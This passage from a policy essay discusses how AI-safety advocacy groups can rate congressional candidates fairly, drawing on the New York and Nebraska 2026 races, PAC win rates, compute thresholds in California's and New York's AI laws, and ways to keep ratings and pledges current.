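A rating that gave credit for supporting the RAISE Act would have tied Bores and Lasher. C4IP's rules, which count sponsoring a bill double, would have given Bores 2 points and Lasher 1. Bores did more work on the bill, but the extra point is poor evidence that he and Lasher would vote differently in Congress. To distinguish them fairly, a group needed evidence about how hard each would push for AI safety if elected.

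CNBC reported that Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the final law but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. A safety group could have asked both candidates what they did when Hochul wanted changes. A legislator who argued with a governor of his own party over the size of a penalty has shown more commitment than one who only signed on to the bill. But the group would have to ask Lasher before assuming that he did no more than sign on.

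Priority is harder to measure than authorship. Counting press articles about each candidate and AI would have favoured Bores, but it would partly have measured his opponents' spending, because he owed much of his national fame to Leading the Future's attacks. A better measure would be what each candidate did before the attacks began, such as how many AI bills he led and how often he raised the subject unprompted. The group could also ask which committee each candidate would request and which bill he would introduce first, since naming a single bill would force him to rank AI against other issues.

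The $8 million that Leading the Future spent to stop Bores is also evidence, because it suggests that the network expected him to cause the industry more trouble than his rivals would. An opponent's spending may be a more reliable sign of a candidate's views than the candidate's own questionnaire answers. But the network may have cared more about warning other state legislators not to write similar laws than about this seat, in which case its spending would reveal little about Lasher.

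To compare expertise, a group could give both candidates the same two pages of a draft bill and an hour to mark them up without staff. The draft might exempt models that a company uses only internally. A candidate who asked why the exemption was there would show useful knowledge, whatever their previous job. Few candidates would agree to this exercise in the month before a primary. Expertise matters less for a member's vote than for drafting and hearings, so a guide should report it separately from policy positions.

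Bores's call in September for coordinated pacing of AI development would have been strong evidence that he prioritized AI safety, but it came three months too late to inform voters. A guide published in June could fairly have told them that both candidates supported the RAISE Act and that Bores had done more to write it.

### How much a donor gains from a close match

Donors have to ask how different the candidates are as well as how good their favourite is. If a donation raises candidate A's chance of beating candidate B by Δp, and a group scores them s_A and s_B, then

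expected gain = Δp × (s_A − s_B).

Suppose a safety group had given Bores 90 and Lasher 80, and that $1 million would have raised Bores's chance of winning by 2 percentage points at Lasher's expense. The donation would have raised the winner's expected score by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. In a race between candidates with scores of 80 and 20, the same change in the chance of winning would raise it by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points, six times as much. A donor who looked only for the highest score would still have picked the New York race, because Bores's 90 is higher than 80.

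Public First might reply that this leaves out other legislators, who were watching what happened to the author of a safety law. If Leading the Future had beaten Bores and nobody had spent money to defend him, some of them might have decided not to propose AI laws. That is a reasonable motive for spending money on a race between two acceptable candidates. But it concerns the campaign's effect on people outside the district, so it belongs in an explanation of the endorsement and shouldn't raise Bores's rating.

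### What Public First did in Nebraska

Public First's support for Ricketts was smaller and came earlier than the contrast with Osborn suggests. Its Republican PAC, Defending Our Values, launched adverts backing him in February 2026. Axios described Ricketts as an advocate of restricting foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. By mid-April the PAC had spent roughly $250,000 on him, and he had yet to face Republican challengers in May, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

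The spending then almost stopped. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists a total of $262,625 for Ricketts as of December 1 and nothing against Osborn. The PAC spent more than five times as much on Carlos De La Cruz in Texas. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) classes all of Public First's money for Ricketts as primary spending. The AI Pact launched in August, so Public First had chosen Ricketts over other Republicans months before Osborn could sign it.

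In July, Public First announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI guardrails. Ricketts wasn't among the four it featured, who were Byron Donalds, Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

Most of the tech money in the Nebraska race had little to do with AI. White reports that Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC network, spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 51 times what Public First spent on Ricketts. She thinks Fairshake probably favoured Ricketts because he sits on the Senate Banking Committee, though Osborn had also spoken well of crypto. A voter who heard that "tech money" was backing Ricketts could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about his AI policy.

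Ricketts won an unusually close contest. Hubbard (2026), in *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects*, attributes the closeness to the state's many nonpartisan voters and a bad year for Republicans, with an unpopular war in Iran and high fuel prices. The result is therefore weak evidence of what Nebraskans thought about either candidate's position on AI.

### Why two safety campaigns could favour different candidates

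Ricketts has a record on one part of AI policy, export controls. In December 2025 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a bill to keep limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Senator Pete Ricketts's office (2025) said export controls were meant to maximise American leadership in computing. By June he was also promoting a bill on the equipment used to make chips. *Ricketts Highlights Efforts to Pass Year-round E15, Combat Communist China* (Senator Pete Ricketts's office, 2026) describes an interview in which he warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it hampered innovation.

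He has been much less supportive of rules for American developers. In remarks carried by Capitol Releases, he argued for unleashing free enterprise and against rules that would discourage other countries from adopting American technology. His floor votes reveal little more about his position, since he was one of 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium on state AI laws. Zephaniah Roe's January tracker had reasonably classed him as focused on the risk of losing a race with China.

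Osborn, a former union leader, had never held office, so he had no votes or bills to compare with these. He signed the AI Pact, promising to advocate for mandatory safety reviews. A safety group could set out what it knew before the election like this.

| Subject | Ricketts | Osborn |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip exports to China | Introduced a bill to keep limits | No record in office |
| Mandatory safety reviews | Warned against measures that hamper innovation | Promised to advocate for them |
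| State AI laws | Voted to strike the 2025 moratorium, as 98 others did | No record in office |

Public First's co-leader Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, stressed to Deseret News (2026) that beating China is important, but he also named privacy, protecting children and testing models before release as the group's three concerns. The aims that matter most here are beating China and testing models, and Ricketts suited the first better than the second. The AI Pact's organisers cared more about domestic rules and data centers, so Osborn met their test by signing, without making any commitment on chips.

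Chip controls can count as a safety policy. If a rival country can't get enough computing power to catch up, American developers may have more time to test their models and Congress may have more time to regulate them. But a senator can support the controls and still oppose using that time to regulate AI.

An invented scoring shows how far the verdict depends on the weight of each subject. A group gives Ricketts 100 for chip controls and 20 for safety reviews. It gives Osborn 70 for safety reviews, because his promise is vague, and an unknown score of c for chips. If the weight on chips is w and the rest goes to reviews, Osborn leads when

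50 × (1 − w) > (100 − c) × w.

If the group puts less than a third of the weight on chips, Osborn leads even if he opposes every export control. With half the weight on chips, he leads only if c is above 50. If he supports the controls as fully as Ricketts does, he leads unless chips get all the weight. So a group that cared about both subjects could have learned more by asking Osborn one question about chip exports than by arguing over the weights.

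Public First also had reasons to back Ricketts that shouldn't affect a rating. It needs Republican allies to get anything through Congress, and an incumbent who was likely to win would still be in the Senate and willing to talk to it. These reasons make sense for an organisation that spends money on elections, but they don't help voters judge which candidate has the better policy.

### Why endorsers win so often

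By CNBC's count, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of their 26 primaries by early July, with two more still to come, and Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Public First's record looks much worse when measured by money. It had spent about $20 million by then, also according to CNBC, so Stan's $15 million for Bores would be three-quarters of the total.

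Groups can get high win rates by picking candidates who would have won without them. Suppose each of Leading the Future's 26 candidates had a 90 percent chance of winning without the network's spending. Even if the spending had no effect, an average of 23.4 would win, and 25 or more would win about a quarter of the time. The real chances may have been different, but the example shows that the network could have won 25 of 26 races without changing any result.

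White found strong signs of this selection across the AI and crypto committees. Of the 171 contests where they spent money, 105 were safe bets, 20 had a likely winner whom the committees backed, and 44 were competitive. The major networks didn't back a single underdog. An advocacy group that only endorses candidates can also favor likely winners. In 2024, 82 percent of the candidates Stand With Crypto endorsed had at least a 75 percent chance of winning, and 32 of the 39 were incumbents.

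A seat that is safe for a party can still have a competitive primary, which is a fair defence of some of this spending. In the spring, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts. Fox News pointed out that all three faced primary challengers and that outside money could be decisive. But President Trump had already endorsed two of them, including Aaron Flint in Montana, so Leading the Future had a good idea of who was likely to win. Safe seats can also become competitive in the general election, and White still listed Flint's district as too close to call the morning after the vote.

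Some of the candidates the two networks had helped in primaries lost the general election. Public First had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he lost in November. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary in North Carolina, and she lost too. So did Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, on whom Leading the Future had spent more than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Public First did better in Colorado, where it had spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to a Democrat. Most of the Republicans the two networks backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

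Leading the Future's overall record is probably better than these defeats suggest, because most of the $10 million it spent on the general election went to safe seats. Candidates backed by AI and crypto committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But $64 million of crypto money went to the Ohio Senate race alone, so the combined totals are a poor guide to how the AI networks did.

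Fairshake's spokesman reported wins in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how predictable they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, about what chance would give. These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from the spokesman's count.

A low win rate doesn't prove a lack of influence either. If a group supports ten long shots and raises each one's chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent, it should expect seven losses and three wins, two more wins than without its support. Another group can expect nine or ten wins without influencing any race if it backs ten candidates who each already have a 95 percent chance.

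Advertising a high win rate can also give a group more influence than its effect on elections justifies. White argues that much of these PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A member who believes a group can end careers may change a vote to avoid its opposition, even if the group's money has never decided a race. Safety groups that publish win rates therefore have a motive to keep them high, and the easiest way to do that is to abandon good candidates who might lose.

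### Measuring influence more honestly

Before it announces any support, a group can record each candidate's chance of winning from an independent forecast. After the election, it can subtract the sum of those chances from the number of wins. This is better than a raw win rate, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the group may know something about a candidate that the forecasters don't.

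Choosing by lottery would give better evidence. Suppose a group finds 40 candidates it would be happy to support and can afford to help 20. It could draw 20 names at random and compare the two sets' vote shares with what forecasters expected. If actual results typically differ from the forecasts by 5 percentage points, the standard error of the comparison is

5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.6 points.

The group could detect an effect of 4 or 5 points but would probably miss one of 1 point. Few political donors would accept a lottery for their largest gifts, and their objection would be reasonable if some races mattered much more than others. A lottery would be easier to try with small standard payments, such as the buys of about $150,000 that crypto committees made in 26 seats.

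### Writing the verdict for one race

National scores help compare members of Congress, but a voter chooses only among the candidates on one ballot. For each race, a safety group should publish a page that compares the candidates on the same subjects, and update it after the primary. A page that praised Ricketts's chip bill in April could have been a fair comparison of the Republican candidates but incomplete by August, once Osborn had taken a position on safety reviews.

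The page needs to explain any preference. Public First could have avoided most of the confusion in Nebraska with a note such as "We supported Senator Ricketts in his primary because of his bill on chip exports. We have taken no position on the general election." Such a note would not hurt the group unless it wanted voters to read more into its support.

Ratings should be on a separate page from endorsements because readers may treat an endorsement as a grade. For example, Public First featured Byron Donalds as a supporter of guardrails, and Leading the Future put $5 million towards his run for governor of Florida. The two networks disagree about state AI laws, so a voter who took both choices as high marks for AI policy would still not know where Donalds stood on those laws.

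Groups also need to be willing to write "both acceptable", which they could do when both candidates meet a minimum standard on the main subjects and the gap between their scores is too small to trust. In the earlier example, the score of a state legislator with one contested vote and one questionnaire had a standard error of 21 points. The gap between two such candidates would have a standard error of about 30 points, so a 10-point lead would be no reason to tell people how to vote.

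Activists may dislike this because it seems to give the author of a law no reward for the extra work. The group can credit authorship on the same page, or with an award, without claiming that the other candidate would be bad for safety. An entry for New York might have read:

"Both candidates are acceptable. Alex Bores helped write the RAISE Act and pushed for a stronger version than the one the governor signed. Micah Lasher cosponsored the act. Voters who most want a member of Congress to lead on AI have some reason to prefer Bores."

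In Nebraska the candidates' strengths were on different subjects, and at least one important answer was missing, so a group that cared about both subjects should have withheld an overall verdict:

"We give no overall verdict. Pete Ricketts introduced a bill to keep limits on AI chip exports to China, but has warned against measures that hamper innovation. Dan Osborn promised to advocate for mandatory safety reviews and has no voting record. We asked both candidates about both subjects and print their full answers below."

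A charity couldn't safely publish either entry, but an advocacy group could. If Osborn had replied that he supported the chip controls too, the group could have changed the second entry to recommend him on AI policy. It could still have endorsed Ricketts for other reasons, as long as it told voters what they were.

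## Keeping ratings and pledges up to date

Suppose a House candidate signed this pledge in late 2025: "I will vote to require independent safety tests for every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations." The threshold came from state law and looked more precise than most campaign promises. By December 2026, the pledge did not cover most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, had released that year.

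### How the 10^26 line went out of date

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly useful model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the same number but added a second test, that the computation cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version follows California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk calls the two states' thresholds identical.

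On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that Anthropic's figures already include the later stages of training, so counting those stages would not put these models above the threshold.

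The candidate's pledge may still cover the largest Claude models, which may have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. But she could vote for a bill that exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models without breaking her pledge. It would require her to support tests for an inefficient model that used 3 × 10^26 operations and can do little harm, but not for an efficient one that used 6 × 10^25 and can help a novice make a biological weapon.

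Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, a threshold ten times lower would last about two years longer (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1), which is one House term or a third of a Senate term. A lower threshold also covers more small companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former Trump adviser, objected that the proposed threshold could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals.

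A different technical measure could age just as badly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A pledge based on loss would have treated three Claude models alike. According to Radar Digital, their losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

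### Rewriting the clause

The group could replace the number with the dangers it had in mind:

"I will vote to require independent safety tests for any general-purpose AI model that could help someone without expert training cause mass deaths, or that could escape its developer's control, however much computation its developer used."

This wording would cover the efficient model and leave out the clumsy one. It would also still make sense if developers learned to train dangerous models with a hundredth of the computation. But voters would find it much harder to tell whether the signer had kept the promise. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous enough to need testing, and experts may disagree about the result. A signer could support a bill with a very narrow definition of danger and insist that it covered every model that mattered.

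The old clause was also harder to check than it looked, because developers know how much computation they used but outsiders usually have to estimate it. One commenter on backslashN's post put a family of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 operations, then lowered that guess after Kaplan's disclosure. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

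The group can recover some of the lost precision by adding a sentence about legislation: "A bill does not meet this promise if it exempts models below a fixed amount of computation and gives no agency the power to change that amount." A voter can check this by reading the bill, without knowing anything about a particular model. The test is strict enough that a federal copy of SB 53 would fail it, because the department can only recommend a new definition to the Legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state adjust the definition by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

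Revenue is another possible threshold. SB 53 reserves some duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's final law replaced its compute test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue appears in company accounts and doesn't shrink when training becomes more efficient. But a revenue threshold would miss a dangerous model built by a small company. According to the findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may someday pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A pledge could use revenue to decide which companies must run a quick screening test, and capability to decide which models need a full one.

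### When federal policy changes

The meaning of a candidate's answer can change even if the candidate's opinion doesn't. Suppose a group had asked in March 2026, "Should the federal government get access to the most capable AI models before their release?" The White House had just called for relying on existing agencies and industry-led standards, so a yes would have suggested the candidate wanted more oversight than the administration did.

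In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. From then on, a candidate could answer yes just because they supported the president's policy. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

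The meaning of a question about blocking dangerous models would have changed in a similar way. In March, a candidate would probably have imagined a future testing law. In July, the same candidate might have thought of an administration that had just pulled a company's products without such a law. A supporter of mandatory tests could reasonably have answered no in July. The group should therefore print the date next to every answer and ask again when the policy behind the question changes. Asking "Should Congress require tests before release, with published standards and a right of appeal?" would have separated support for a testing law from support for the administration's action.

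New subjects can also come up after a rubric is written. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A rubric from January might have no row for this. The group should add one, mark earlier respondents "not asked", and give them time to reply before it scores anyone.

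Waiting for policy to settle isn't a good alternative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A rating group has an easier choice because it can correct a rubric far more quickly than a legislature can amend a law. It can publish early as long as readers can see which version they are reading.

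### When politicians change their minds

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted data centers before he backed a temporary moratorium in August 2026. A guide written that spring would have listed him as a supporter of new data centers, misleading voters who read it in October. Replacing that entry with "supports a moratorium" would also have misled them, because it would have hidden how recently he had changed his position. The guide should list both positions with their dates and describe the moratorium as temporary, since Abbott could support data centers again when it ends.

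Newsom's record on frontier models is harder to summarise. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a broad safety bill, and a year later he signed the narrower SB 53. Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thought the narrower approach had been a mistake. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

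In November Governor Newsom's administration recommended mandatory standards, along with powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents these as an extension of his existing policy and doesn't mention the veto. A rating should keep the veto on his page. It should also distinguish the order, which agencies had to carry out, from the recommendations, which were not yet law.

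### Giving old evidence less weight

A group that wants one number can gradually reduce the weight of old evidence. A common formula gives an item that is t months old the weight

w = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for the weight to fall by half. Suppose a candidate made a statement 18 months ago that scored 0 and another 3 months ago that scored 100. The plain average is 50. With a half-life of 12 months, the weights are 0.35 and 0.84, and the weighted average is

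(0.35 × 0 + 0.84 × 100) / (0.35 + 0.84) ≈ 70.

The choice of half-life matters a lot.

| Half-life | Weight of the older statement | Weight of the newer statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 24 months | 0.59 | 0.92 | 61 |
| 12 months | 0.35 | 0.84 | 70 |
| 6 months | 0.13 | 0.71 | 85 |

Reducing the weight of older actions gradually is fairer than giving each Congress its own weight, as C4IP does, because an action in late December then doesn't suddenly lose value when a new Congress meets in January.

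A group can estimate the half-life by asking the same politicians the same yes-or-no question a year apart. If a quarter of them reverse their answers, a year-old answer is right 75 percent of the time and wrong 25 percent. The difference has fallen from 100 points to 50, so the half-life is one year. If only a tenth reverse each year, the difference is 80 points after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three, so the half-life is slightly over three years. A twelve-month half-life therefore suits a subject on which a quarter of politicians change sides every year, as might have been true of data centers in 2026, but it is probably too short for most others.

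The formula also leaves a score unchanged as its evidence ages if no new evidence comes in. If the candidate in the example says nothing more for two years, both weights fall to a quarter of their old values and the score remains 70, even though the newest evidence is now 27 months old. To prevent this, the group can add up the weights and withdraw the score when the total falls below a minimum. The two statements start with a total weight of 1.19, so with a minimum of 0.5, the group would withdraw the score after about 15 months of silence.

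### Conversions just before an election

Giving older evidence less weight rewards politicians who change their position shortly before voters read the rating. Suppose a senator voted against safety bills 30, 24, 18 and 12 months before the election, then published two supportive posts a month before it. If votes and posts count equally, the plain average is 33 out of 100. With a 12-month half-life, the two posts outweigh the four votes and the score rises to 60.

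Giving older evidence less weight also discounts what may be the best evidence of conviction. A senator who called for testing in 2023, when few voters were asking about it, had less to gain than one who did so in October 2026.

One remedy is to discount old votes more slowly than old statements. If votes have a half-life of four years and posts keep their one-year half-life, the senator's score falls from 60 to 39. The group could also leave statements from the last 90 days out of the score and print them beside it. That would be unfair to a politician who had changed position for a good reason, such as an AI system breaking into outside computers in September, but voters would still see the new statement, and the politician could get credit for it in the next edition.

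When a candidate changes position, it's better to record the change without guessing at the motive. A note such as "opposed testing until September 2026; now supports it" lets voters decide whether to believe the change. The group's lobbyists can also use the note to see whom to call after the election, when a recent convert can show they meant it by cosponsoring a bill.

### Rules for upkeep

Every entry needs the date of its evidence and the date somebody last checked it. Without the second date, readers can't tell a position that has stayed the same since 2024 from one that nobody has checked since then. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 website scorecard, for example, stayed online without revision.

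The group should give the rubric a version number, such as 2027.1, and list that number with each grade. When the rules change, the group should publish one round of grades under both the old and new versions, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new rubric for a change in the members, as they could with AJP Action's 2026 grades.

Old scores should stay visible, because politicians and journalists will have quoted them and a group that deletes its mistakes is hard to trust. Each old page should show the word "superseded" next to the grade, not just in a banner at the top, and link to the new page.

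Pledges need an expiry date in their text, like the model pledge's, because the group can't change what signers agreed to by editing its website. In the 10^26 case, the group should write to every signer, explain that the threshold no longer serves its purpose, and ask for a new signature on the rewritten clause. Signers who don't reply remain bound by the old text until it expires. The group should be lenient in one case, when a signer votes for a strong bill that is based on capabilities and leaves out some harmless model above the threshold. Her vote may break the wording of the old promise, but the group should record that she kept its purpose.

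Fixed revision dates keep a rating group from changing its rules only when its allies score badly. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a review of SB 53's definitions every January 1, starting in 2027. Following a similar schedule, a rating group could revise its rubric each January and again after any major federal law, then freeze it from August until election day. During the freeze, it would still add new votes and statements, with their dates, but wouldn't change how it graded them.

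Most of the cost of this work is people's time. Rerunning a search like Roe's four times a year would cost about $1,200. Having a person then spend ten minutes each quarter checking each of the 535 members would take about 357 hours a year and cost roughly $14,000 at $40 an hour. Checking challengers would add a good deal more in election years. A group that can raise money for only one election should cover fewer races or plan from the start to close the project.

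Planning the closure of a ratings project is better than letting it go out of date. The group can publish a last edition at the end of a Congress, mark every page "final, no longer updated", and release the evidence and rubric so that another organisation can continue the work. It should also tell the remaining pledge signers who, if anyone, will keep track of their votes.
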